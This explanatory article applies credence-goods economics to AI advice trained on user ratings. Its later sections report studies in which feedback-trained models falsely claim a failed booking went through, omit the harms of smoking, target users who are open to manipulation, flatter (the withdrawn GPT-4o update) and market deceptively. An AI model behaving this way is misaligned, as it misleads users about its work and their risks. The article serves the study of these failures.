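# Why preference feedback cannot see delayed harms from AI advice

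## What is a credence good, and how are ratings of AI advice collected?

A credence good is a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Medical treatment and car repair are the standard examples. Even when the patient recovers or the car starts, the customer cannot tell whether a simpler, cheaper job would have been enough. Economists have studied these markets since the 1970s, mainly to learn how doctors, mechanics and other experts behave towards clients who cannot check their work.

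Advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems has much in common with these services. People ask chatbots about diets, taxes and pensions, and developers train and test the chatbots partly on preference feedback, meaning ratings or comparisons of answers by users or paid raters. Much of this is interaction-time feedback, which the rater gives during the conversation or just afterwards, before the advice has had its effect. If following the advice leads to a loss some months later (a delayed harm), the rating already in the data does not reflect that loss.

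### Search, experience and credence

The classification goes back to a 1970 paper by the economist Phillip Nelson, who sorted a product's qualities by when the buyer can discover them. Nelson's *Advertising as Information* (1974) restates the idea with two examples. The style of a dress is a search quality, because the shopper can inspect it before paying. The taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality, because the shopper has to buy the tuna to taste it. A seller can fool the buyer of an experience good once, and the buyer's main defence is to stop buying that brand.

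Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods to Nelson's scheme, with repair services as a typical case. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, imagine a car that needs only a motor adjustment. If the mechanic replaces the entire engine instead, the car also runs again, and the driver notices no difference except in the bill. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, write that the customer can judge whether the service was sufficient but not whether it was necessary.

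Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that economists also use the term in a slightly different sense, for goods whose buyers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it. Examples include organic food and tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods. A single can of tuna can have qualities of every kind, since the shopper can read its weight before buying it and learn its taste by eating it, but cannot observe whether it was caught by dolphin-friendly methods.

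AI advice mostly resembles the repair shop. The user can read the answer and so knows what the chatbot supplied, but usually does not know whether the case called for that answer. How serious this is depends on the user's expertise. Dulleck and Kerschbamer remark that a customer who can perform the diagnosis himself may face no credence problem, and a tax accountant who asks a chatbot a tax question is roughly in that position.

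Nelson classified qualities rather than whole products, which is useful here because one chatbot answer can have qualities of different kinds. Its tone, length and clarity are search qualities, which the user can judge on a first reading. Whether a suggested recipe works is an experience quality, which the user learns by making it. Whether a user with a sore knee needed the scan that the chatbot recommended may be a credence quality. A rating at the end of the conversation is good evidence about tone and clarity, but for the recipe and the scan it is a forecast by someone who asked because they did not know the answer.

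### How developers turn ratings into training

The best-known way to use such ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are predicted to rate highly. Before RLHF, the developer trains a language model to predict text, using a huge collection of articles, books and websites. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps that follow. The model writes several answers to the same request, and human annotators rank them on a criterion such as helpfulness. The developer then fits a second model, the reward model, to the rankings so that it can score any answer, including those no person has rated.

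In the usual version, the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers fix the probability that a rater prefers A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73 percent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores until these probabilities match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some developers leave out the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the same sort of comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation.

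The score r depends on the request and the answer. It does not reflect what the user did next or how it turned out unless someone collects that information and adds it.

Paid annotators supply many of the comparisons. They judge examples on a screen, usually about somebody else's problem, so they would not see any consequences even if they waited. Their instructions can be loose. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues quote an influential 2022 paper on training assistants to be helpful and harmless, whose researchers let the crowdworkers interpret both words as they saw fit. They also cite experiments by Wu and Aji in which raters judged answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Length and grammar are search qualities, but factual accuracy is one only for a rater who already knows the fact or looks it up.

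Ratings also come from users of the finished product, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or choose between two answers shown side by side. Unlike annotators, users live with the results of the advice, but they rate it in the chat, usually before those results appear.

Developers can also use a language model to judge the answers. They give it an instruction and two candidate answers, and it picks the better one. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues report an estimate that this costs about a tenth as much as human ranking. Developers can also put a written standard in the prompt. In one such prompt, the AI company Anthropic instructed the model to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. An AI judge may have more medical information than a crowdworker and catch a dangerous sentence that the crowdworker would miss, but it still judges the same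 text at the same point, without information about what later happened to the user.

It is hard to tell how much each of these sources counts in a current system. The most informative account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI described reinforcement learning with several reward signals, each with its own weight, but did not publish the weights. The signals covered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave), and whether users liked them. The withdrawn update had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the primary signal, which had kept flattery in check. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI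 researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, believed this was the first time the company had added a reward based on thumbs data. OpenAI had already conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

User reactions mattered a second time, when OpenAI decided whether to release the update. The company had tested it on a small number of users, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns looked good. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the user data and released the update, began reversing it within days, and later called the launch the wrong decision. It then committed to blocking launches over qualitative warnings even when user tests look good.

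On this evidence, direct user approval was one of several training signals in the spring of 2025, and it carried enough weight at the end of the process to override the testers' judgment. The other signals do not automatically catch the delayed harms that user approval misses. A correctness check can settle whether a sum is right because the correct answer already exists when the model responds. Checking pension advice against written principles can establish that it is polite, cautious and consistent with published rules, but cannot show how the pension will turn out in twenty years. General practice had changed little by 2026. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, find that preference learning still relies largely on feedback gathered right after an interaction, often before users have acted on an answer, verified it or experienced its consequences.

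### Late outcomes and unattributable outcomes

An obvious remedy is to ask later. Whether that works depends on why the user could not judge the advice at the time.

Y₁ is what happens to a person who follows a piece of advice, and Y₀ is what would have happened to the same person without it. The value of the advice is Y₁ − Y₀. Sometimes Y₁ takes a while to arrive, but the user can easily guess Y₀ once it does. This is a late outcome, which the user will eventually see and can trace to the advice. Advice with a late outcome is an experience good with a lag, like a can of tuna that the shopper opens three months after buying it. In other cases the user never sees Y₁, or sees it but has no idea what Y₀ would have been. This is an unattributable outcome, and it makes the advice a true credence good.

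*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) gives an example of a late outcome. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His blood bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. As he improved, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still stable two weeks after he went home.

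The evidence against the bromide is strong, but the evidence about the chatbot is weaker because the physicians never obtained the conversation. The man had read there that bromide can replace chloride, which the physicians thought likely referred to other uses, such as cleaning. When Eichenberger and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 the question themselves, the reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Their test shows that such an answer was possible, but it can't establish what this patient read.

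Even so, somebody could trace this outcome to the advice. A rating on the day of the conversation would have come before he took any bromide. If he had been asked four months later, he would have had a hospital record and a diagnosis of bromide poisoning. Y₀ is also fairly clear, because people who eat ordinary salt do not develop bromide poisoning from it. But tracing the cause took work, and the patient, who had blamed the neighbour, needed help. The physicians identified bromide with help from poison-control specialists and because bromide poisoning was already a known condition, which may once have contributed to as many as 8 percent of psychiatric admissions. The patient also reported acne, fatigue and poor sleep. If a smaller dose had caused only those symptoms, he might well have blamed age or stress, and the same advice would have had an unattributable outcome.

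Retirement planning has this second property from the start. In Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, the finance professor Pawan Jain imagines Suzy, a recently retired 63-year-old woman who asks a chatbot when to start drawing Social Security, the American state pension, and how to limit the tax on her savings. The chatbot recommends claiming now and converting a certain sum from her retirement plan. The advice may not account for her spouse being younger and in poor health, which can reverse the recommendation on when to claim. It also may not account for the conversion, which will raise her premiums for Medicare, her public health insurance, two years later.

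The premium comes late, but it arrives as a bill, and a careful person could connect it with the conversion. The effect of the claiming date is harder to notice. Suzy's monthly payments will look normal to her because she has no second retirement, with a claiming age other than 63, to compare them with. An actuary who knew when both spouses had died could work out what waiting would have paid, but Suzy would no longer be alive to rate the advice. Even that calculation would partly measure luck, since advice to delay can be sound for a healthy couple and still lose money if one of them dies the following spring.

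Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, also describes cases where customers cannot tell from the result whether an expert served them well. Brake shoes changed too early work just as well as shoes that replaced faulty ones, and a patient who loses a healthy appendix gets along fine. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so the pain does not prove that the dentist neglected anything.

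A follow-up survey about Suzy's claiming date would therefore add little information to her first rating. She could report that she is content with her pension, but she could have predicted that in the chat. Attempts to count the damage have the same limit. Live Science cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults in which 19 percent said they had lost more than $100 by following financial advice from an AI chatbot. The survey came from Pearl.com, which sells access to human professionals and so has an interest in the result. Jain still thinks the figure is probably too low, because people can report only the losses they noticed.

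Much of what AI systems produce raises none of these difficulties. A programmer who asks for a function can run it and often see within seconds whether it passes its tests. The same goes for a spreadsheet formula or a proof that a computer can check. Developers can score such work automatically, without asking people to rate it. But a quick check covers only what it tests. A login page can work on the first try and still store passwords so badly that a thief can read them. The owner may learn of the flaw when the passwords turn up for sale, or may never find out where the thief got them.

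## When do human experts mistreat clients who cannot check their work?

Whether a mechanic cheats a driver who knows nothing about engines depends partly on what the mechanic earns from each kind of job. Dulleck and Kerschbamer built a simple model of this, and many later experiments on credence goods test parts of it. In the model, experts treat uninformed customers properly if either the customers can see which service they received or the expert is liable when the service fails. In laboratory experiments, liability worked roughly as well as the model implies, but letting customers see the service made hardly any difference.

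### One diagnosis, two treatments

A customer in the model knows that something is wrong but not how serious it is. The problem is serious with probability h and minor with probability 1 − h. Only the expert learns which it is, by examining the customer. The expert can then give a cheap treatment, which cures only a minor problem, or a costly one, which cures either kind. A cure is worth v to the customer, whichever treatment is used.

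| Treatment given | Minor problem | Serious problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Cure | No cure (undertreatment) |
| Costly | Cure (overtreatment) | Cure |

Undertreatment means providing too little service to solve the problem, and overtreatment means providing more, or costlier, service than the customer needs. Only undertreatment leaves the problem unsolved, so customers notice it but not overtreatment. They may also miss overcharging, which is billing for a service the expert did not provide, such as charging for a costly treatment after giving a cheap one.

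Dulleck and Kerschbamer consider two protections for customers. Under verifiability, customers can observe which treatment they received, though not whether they needed it, and this rules out overcharging. Drivers seek verifiability when they ask a mechanic for the old part. Under liability, the expert must pay if the treatment fails to solve the problem. The model uses a strict version, in which the expert cannot give the cheap treatment to a customer with a serious problem, so liability rules out undertreatment. Neither protection directly rules out overtreatment, so preventing it in the model depends on prices.

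Several other assumptions matter. All customers have the same h and v, and they know what each treatment costs the expert. Customers who accept a diagnosis also go through with the treatment, as they might when a mechanic has already taken the gearbox apart. The expert never misdiagnoses, and gives the right treatment when both treatments would earn the expert the same amount.

### Prices that remove the motive to cheat

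Suppose a cure is worth 10, the treatments cost the expert 2 and 6, and half of all customers have the serious problem. Customers can see which treatment they get. The expert cares about the margin on each treatment, which is its price minus its cost.

| Prices (cheap, costly) | Margins (cheap, costly) | What pays the expert best |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 7 | 3 and 1 | Cheap treatment for everyone |
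| 5 and 11 | 3 and 5 | Costly treatment for everyone |
| 4 and 8 | 2 and 2 | No difference |

With prices of 5 and 7, the expert has a motive to give everybody the cheap treatment, and customers with a serious problem pay 5 and stay ill. With prices of 5 and 11, the costly treatment earns more, and customers with a minor problem pay 11 for something they did not need. With prices of 4 and 8, the expert earns 2 either way and has no financial reason to misreport the diagnosis. In general, the motive disappears when

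$$p_H - c_H = p_L - c_L$$

where p and c are the price and the cost, H marks the costly treatment and L the cheap one.

Customers cannot see the diagnosis, but they can work out the expert's margins before they walk in. A customer who does so will prefer the 4-and-8 price list to the 5-and-7 list, even though an honest expert would charge an average of 6 under either. Under 5 and 7, the customer expects to get the cheap treatment, which costs 5 and has even odds of delivering a cure worth 10, so the average gain is zero. Under 4 and 8, the customer expects a certain cure at an average price of 6, for a gain of 4. Nobody who understood the 5-and-11 list would accept it, because they would expect to get the treatment priced at 11, which is more than the cure is worth.

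This gives experts a reason to choose equal margins. If everyone gets the right treatment, each cure is worth 10 and costs 4 on average, which leaves a surplus of 6 for the expert and the customer to share. Giving everyone the costly treatment leaves 4, and giving everyone the cheap one leaves 3. A monopolist can keep most of the surplus, so it earns the most by setting prices that customers can trust. Competition lowers the margins but keeps them equal.

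If experts are liable for fixing the problem but customers cannot verify which treatment they received, customers assume they will be billed the higher price, so the expert may as well post a single price for both treatments. The expert then picks the cheapest treatment that works, because the expert pays for any extra parts. For example, a garage that can bill for a new engine without installing it has no reason to install one the car doesn't need. If customers have both protections, overtreatment is the only mistreatment still possible, and the expert has no motive for it unless the costly treatment has the larger profit margin. If customers have neither, the expert gives the cheap treatment and bills for the costly one. Customers who foresee this pay very little or stay away, and the market may collapse.

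Dulleck and Kerschbamer doubted how far this carries over to real garages. A garage with equal margins would earn as much on a fuse as on a new engine, and they expected most drivers to punish it with malicious gossip. A fully booked garage has less reason to replace an engine unnecessarily, because the work takes up hours it could sell to another customer. They therefore suggested choosing an expert with a long queue.

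Liability is also harder to enforce when a bad repair takes time to fail. A longer warranty would cover more of those failures, but it gives the car more time to break down for reasons unrelated to the mechanic's work. A driver with a full warranty also has less reason to look after the car. In medicine, some illnesses have no cure, so a patient who stays ill has not necessarily received too little care.

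### The 2011 laboratory experiment

Dulleck and colleagues turned the model into a game and had 936 students play it for money, with the same values as in the example above. Each group had four sellers and four customers, who kept their roles for 16 rounds. In every round the sellers posted two prices between 1 and 11, and each customer decided whether to trade. If a customer stayed away, both sides received 1.6 points. If the customer traded, the seller learned which treatment the customer needed, chose one, and sent a bill. Customers then saw only their own payoff, except under verifiability, where they also knew which treatment they had received.

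The experiment had 16 conditions, one for each combination of liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. In the basic version, the computer matched sellers and customers at random, and customers could not recognise a seller they had met before. The model implied no trade without liability or verifiability, and full trade with correct treatment if either was present. The results, in percent, were quite different from these predictions.

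| | Neither | Verifiability | Liability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who traded | 45 | 50 | 82 | 82 |
| Share of possible gains realised | 18 | 16 | 84 | 81 |
| Undertreatment | 53 | 60 | impossible | impossible |
| Overtreatment | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Overcharging | 88 | impossible | 75 | impossible |

The undertreatment rate covers only customers with a serious problem, and the other two rates cover only those with a minor one. Verifiability necessarily stopped overcharging, but it had no measurable effect on trade or the quality of treatment. Without liability, customers earned about 1 point per round, less than the 1.6 they would have received by not trading. They learned this slowly. After being undertreated, 32 percent traded again in the next round, compared with 57 percent after a sufficient treatment. But they could learn little about the seller from a sufficient treatment,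 because half of all customers had a minor problem that even the most dishonest seller would cure.

The failure was partly due to prices. The model predicted that under verifiability sellers would charge 6 for the minor treatment and 10 for the major one, for a margin of 4 on each. Sellers set equal margins only about 4 percent of the time. They most often charged 6 and 8, which looks fair because, with honest treatment, the seller and the customer would each gain 4 from a minor problem and 2 from a serious one. But the seller then earns 2 more by giving the minor treatment to a customer with a serious problem.

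Even when both treatments earned sellers the same margin, sellers were not as honest as the model assumes. At prices of 4 and 8, they overtreated 38 percent of the customers who had a minor problem, though this figure rests on few cases because sellers posted those prices only 17 times out of 704. Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2016), in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, trace such behaviour to how sellers feel about their customers' earnings. The cheap treatment leaves the customer with 6 and the seller with 2, while the costly one leaves both with 2. A seller who dislikes earning less than the customer can therefore overtreat to close the gap without losing any money. A further experiment, with 128 participants and fixed prices, supported this explanation. Fewer than a quarter of the sellers put their own money first and then helped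 the customer whenever helping was free, as the model assumes. Many of the others cared about fairness or total gains, and a minority behaved spitefully.

Liability works better with such a mixed group. Spiteful sellers cannot undertreat, and they gain nothing by overtreating, because they can charge the high price anyway and the extra treatment only costs them money. Customers paid more under liability, an average of 7.8 points compared with 7.1 without either protection. Liability was also unusually strong in the laboratory because the software prevented sellers from providing an insufficient treatment, whereas a real customer has to notice the failure, prove it and get compensation.

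In the conditions with reputation, customers could recognise sellers and remember their own dealings with them, but could not see how other customers had fared. Without liability or verifiability, trade rose from 45 to 63 percent and overcharging fell from 88 to 62 percent. Undertreatment stayed about the same, at 56 percent, so sellers gained from the extra trust without providing better treatment. Huck, Lünser and Tyran had found large effects of reputation in an otherwise similar game about experience goods. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation mattered more there because customers always detected cheating, while in their own game it could go unnoticed.

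When customers could choose among the four sellers in their group, again without liability or verifiability, the average bill dropped from 7.1 to 5.4 points and trade rose to 73 percent. This competition brought no gain in efficiency, because undertreatment also rose, from 53 to 73 percent. The 2011 paper found no clear effect of competition on undertreatment overall, but Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods – a Survey of Recent Lab and Field Experiments*, call this increase significant. Adding reputation to competition raised trade to 85 percent but left undertreatment at 64 percent. With both liability and competition, the players realised 92 percent of the possible gains.

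Students may not behave like people who repair things for a living. Kerschbamer and Sutter report a repeat of the game with 96 car mechanics as sellers. As before, liability raised efficiency and verifiability made no noticeable difference. The mechanics overtreated more than students did, though the gap shrank as they played more rounds. One possible reason is that mechanics hear about inadequate repairs but rarely about excessive ones.

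### Taxis, computers and teeth

Overtreatment was rare in the laboratory, but researchers have often found it elsewhere. In a 2013 study, Balafoutas and colleagues sent undercover passengers with GPS loggers on 348 taxi rides in Athens. The passengers travelled in threes, taking separate taxis from the same rank to the same destination at almost the same time. One named the destination in Greek, another also spoke Greek but mentioned not knowing the city, and the third said the same in English.

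Taxi drivers have a kind of liability, because they don't get the fare if they never reach the destination. They can still cheat by taking detours, which is overtreatment, or by overcharging. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reports that about 45 percent of drivers took at least a short detour, and that detours were about twice as long for passengers who had said they did not know the city. Drivers overcharged 6 percent of Greek speakers and 23 percent of English speakers. The tariff is the same across Greece, so a Greek visitor to Athens might know it, while a foreigner probably would not. Drivers cheated mostly where they thought the passenger could not check, though the study cannot rule out that some drivers simply treat foreigners worse.

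Detours cost passengers less than one euro on average, while an inflated bill added about three euros. In a later Athens experiment, the share of drivers who overcharged rose from 20 to 37 percent when passengers mentioned that their employer would refund the fare.

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016), in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, looked for the same effect in computer repair. According to Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016), undercover customers took computers with the same faulty memory module to 61 Austrian shops. All customers followed the same script, except that half said they had insurance. The average bill was about 70 euros without insurance and more than 80 percent higher with it, according to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer. The shops had mainly replaced parts that still worked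 and billed for more time than they had worked. When the researchers surveyed repair shops about the difference, the shops' main explanation was that insured customers worry less about the price.

In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, the same three economists later tested whether customers could protect themselves by looking up the fault first. Undercover customers offered a correct guess about the fault, a wrong guess or no guess. A correct guess did not lower the price, and a wrong guess doubled it. Customers usually cannot tell whether a diagnosis they found online is right, so saying nothing was safer.

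In the dental study, Gottschalk and colleagues sent one patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Zurich. Fifty of them, or 28 percent, recommended treatment anyway. Dentists did so more often when the patient appeared to have low socioeconomic status.

Some of those fifty dentists may have made an honest mistake. *The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services* (Liu, Rasch and colleagues, 2020) extends the Dulleck and Kerschbamer model to experts who sometimes misdiagnose. With the numbers used above, an expert whose diagnosis is right with probability q creates an average surplus of 1 + 5q by acting on it. Giving everyone the costly treatment creates 4. An expert who is right less than 60 percent of the time therefore does more good by ignoring the diagnosis and treating every customer as a serious case. Half of those customers would get treatment they did not need,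 even though the expert was doing the best they could. We therefore cannot tell from an overtreatment rate alone whether experts are greedy, cautious or unskilled. The computer and taxi experiments separate these causes better, because a shop's skill should not depend on whether the customer has insurance.

Removing an expert's profit from treatment does not guarantee good advice. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a laboratory experiment by Greiner and colleagues in which one physician made the diagnosis and another provided the treatment. Overtreatment fell by 26 percent, but undertreatment rose by 19 percent, and the gain in efficiency was small and statistically insignificant. An experiment with medical students found a similar trade-off between payment schemes: patients tended to get too much care when the doctor earned a fee for each service, and too little when the doctor earned a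 fixed sum per patient.

### How the researchers knew the right treatment

In all of these studies, the researchers could judge the expert without relying on the client. In the laboratory, a computer assigned each customer a minor or a serious problem, so the researchers knew the right treatment in every round. In the computer repair study, the economists planted the fault themselves. In Athens, the researchers compared three simultaneous rides, using the shortest as the standard for the other two, and calculated the correct fare from the GPS record and the official tariff. That standard slightly favors the drivers, because if all three took a detour, the shortest detour would count as the direct route.

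The dental study had the weakest standard because it depended on a professional judgment that the patient needed no treatment. Dentists can disagree about a doubtful tooth, whereas nobody can dispute that a memory module has failed. In each case, though, the standard existed before the expert gave any advice and did not depend on how the client felt about the advice. Measuring overtreatment by another kind of adviser, including a chatbot, requires a standard like that, and getting one takes work. The dental researchers needed 180 appointments to learn how dentists respond to a single set of teeth, and their result is of little use for estimating how often the same dentists miss a cavity.

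### Experts who are honest anyway

The same studies found considerable honesty that financial incentives do not explain. In the 2011 experiment, 27 percent of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds even though neither liability nor verifiability applied and customers could not recognise individual sellers. Overcharging was so common in that condition that some of these sellers must have overcharged too. In Athens, drivers charged 77 percent of the foreign passengers correctly, although they could keep every extra euro and were unlikely to meet the passenger again. In Zurich, 130 of the 180 dentists told the patient that no treatment was necessary.

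Promises also seem to reduce cheating. In an experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report, sellers who had made a non-binding promise to a customer cheated less, possibly because they would have felt guilty about breaking it. Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck's findings suggest choosing experts for their attitude to clients as well as for their training. This is difficult for clients, who usually cannot judge an expert's attitude any better than they can judge the diagnosis.

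Honest experts can make cheating more profitable for dishonest ones. In a theoretical model by Fong and colleagues, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer summarise, some experts always recommend the right treatment, but customers cannot tell which experts those are. Customers therefore become more willing to accept recommendations. A dishonest expert can then charge more for the wrong treatment, and cheating becomes profitable in some markets where it would not be if every expert were selfish.

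## Does an AI trained on approval behave like such an expert?

Like a mechanic, a chatbot that gives advice works out what someone needs and then provides a service. Users do not pay for each answer as drivers pay for each repair, but an answer can earn approval during training. If approval takes the place of the fee, much of the Dulleck and Kerschbamer model applies.

| Expert service | AI advice |
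|---|---|
| Diagnosis | An estimate of what the user needs, based on what the user has typed |
| Treatment | The answer, including any steps it recommends |
| Price | A user's rating, or the reward model's prediction of one |
| Cost to the expert | Little difference between answers, since a warning is about as easy to write as reassurance |
| Verifiability | Partial: the user can read the answer but often cannot see the searches or calculations behind it |
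| Liability | None within the rating, unless the developer adds a penalty for advice that fails |

The comparison is weakest on diagnosis. The expert in the basic model always knows what is wrong, but a chatbot cannot examine a sore knee and depends on the user to mention the right symptoms, so some of its bad advice will come from ignorance. Human experts have the same problem, and Erlei and Meub add in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024) that clients who cannot judge quality give experts little reason to become more skilled.

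All three kinds of mistreatment have a counterpart in chatbot advice. Suppose a woman describes a new kind of headache and adds that she is probably just stressed, and the chatbot agrees and suggests rest. If the headache is an early sign of something serious, this is undertreatment, but she feels relieved and may well click thumbs-up. An example of overtreatment is giving a man with an ordinary cold a list of supplements, a referral to a specialist and an offer to draw up a recovery plan. He recovers, as he would have anyway, and credits the plan. A chatbot overcharges when it claims credit for work it hasn't done, for example by saying it has checked a deduction against this year's tax rules when it has looked nothing up or, on a smaller scale, by giving a "3.7 percent" risk of an audit that it never calculated.

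### Selection without a motive

Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, which is all the comparison with mechanics needs. The most natural objection is that mechanics overtreat for money, which a language model has no use for, but the argument does not depend on greed.

An experiment at Meta shows this with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji, or "Love reaction". Only about 0.1 percent of messages get one. The researchers then had a language model write four answers to each prompt and trained it on the answer with the best score. They kept separate reward models for helpfulness and safety throughout and varied only the weight on hearts.

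With the largest weight, users gave 28 percent more hearts. The model's tone became more cheerful, and it said goodbye more often, which nobody at Meta had asked for. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often use the emoji to close a conversation. The share of answers containing the word rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent, and in some conversations the model said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Helpfulness scores fell by 16 percent. A smaller weight lowered them by only 4 percent and still increased hearts by 9.7 percent. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

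The heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, so this signal pushed towards less service. Rewarding long conversations would presumably push towards more service. Whether approval leads to undertreatment or overtreatment therefore depends on which kind of approval the developer counts.

An earlier set of simulations produced worse behaviour than needless goodbyes, which are harmless. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models simulating users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure, and they tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. After training, the model often claimed that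 the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. This is almost a textbook case of overcharging. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the trained model left out the drawbacks.

The researchers also ran a version in which only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users from cues in their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

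Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward such behaviour, and they call the setting with harmful actions unrealistic. Their results are therefore evidence of what training does when such users exist, but provide little evidence of how many there are. They expect some to exist partly because people may rate an answer highly before its bad effects appear. When the trained models were allowed to reason in a hidden scratchpad, some of their reasoning looked strategic, but most of it justified whatever training had rewarded.

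*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) later found a similar pattern in simulated selling. Training models to win over an audience raised sales by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 percent, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a public product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI released it over two days, starting on Thursday, April 24. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, these problems had led OpenAI to change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

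The update combined the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal with changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI thought user feedback had likely amplified the sycophancy. But it did not report a comparison between versions with and without the thumbs signal, so it is unknown how much of the effect came from ratings.

The update violated OpenAI's own Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The automatic evaluations covered mathematics, coding, general chat and personality, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

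Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI had already said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback. This should catch answers people come to regret, but not losses they never notice, such as those from claiming a pension at the wrong age.

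The episode was over within days because anybody could see the flattery. If an update had made pension advice slightly worse in the same even tone, a weekend of monitoring would probably not have revealed the change.

### Language models as sellers

Two sets of experiments had language models play the credence goods game. Both use the set-up and values of the 2011 laboratory experiment, with competing sellers.

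In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, play single-round games. The prompt either gave the model no objective or told it to maximise its own payoff, to maximise both players' total payoff, or to care only about fairness. When models played both sides without liability, no customer approached an expert, whatever the objective. The customers had reason to be wary, because both the selfish experts and those without an objective planned to cheat. With liability, every customer traded.

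Human experts in the same one-round game cheated much less. Between 15 and 20 percent overcharged, though about 30 percent planned to cheat at least one of their four customers. Without liability or verifiability, 66 percent of human customers approached a human expert, while 44 to 50 percent approached the model, depending on what data it had received. With liability, this difference disappeared. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model because it was instructed to maximise the expert's earnings, while the human experts could follow their consciences.

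One version of the model was shown 300 purchasing decisions by human customers. Under verifiability it charged 4 and 8, the equal-margin prices that are supposed to remove the motive to cheat. Customers responded as the theory suggests, and 67 percent approached it. The model then gave all of them the cheap treatment, although it gained nothing from this.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on both sides and added markets that ran for 16 rounds. They compared these with the 2011 human markets. The table shows the percentage of customers with a serious problem who received the cheap treatment in markets where sellers competed and were not liable.

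| | Human sellers | No objective | Own payoff | Fairness | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 73 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 6 |
| Reputation | 64 | 87 | 100 | 5 | 3 |
| Verifiability | 53 | 100 | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 36 | 99 | 100 | 2 | 13 |

Human sellers fall in the middle because some are honest and some are not. A single sentence in the prompt moves the model from nearly always undertreating to nearly never doing so, while reputation and verifiability make little difference to it. Competition lowered prices, so customers of model sellers given no objective earned slightly more per round than the human customers had (1.6 points against 1.2), although almost everyone with a serious problem stayed ill. Sellers told to maximise the total payoff charged even less and lost money as a result.

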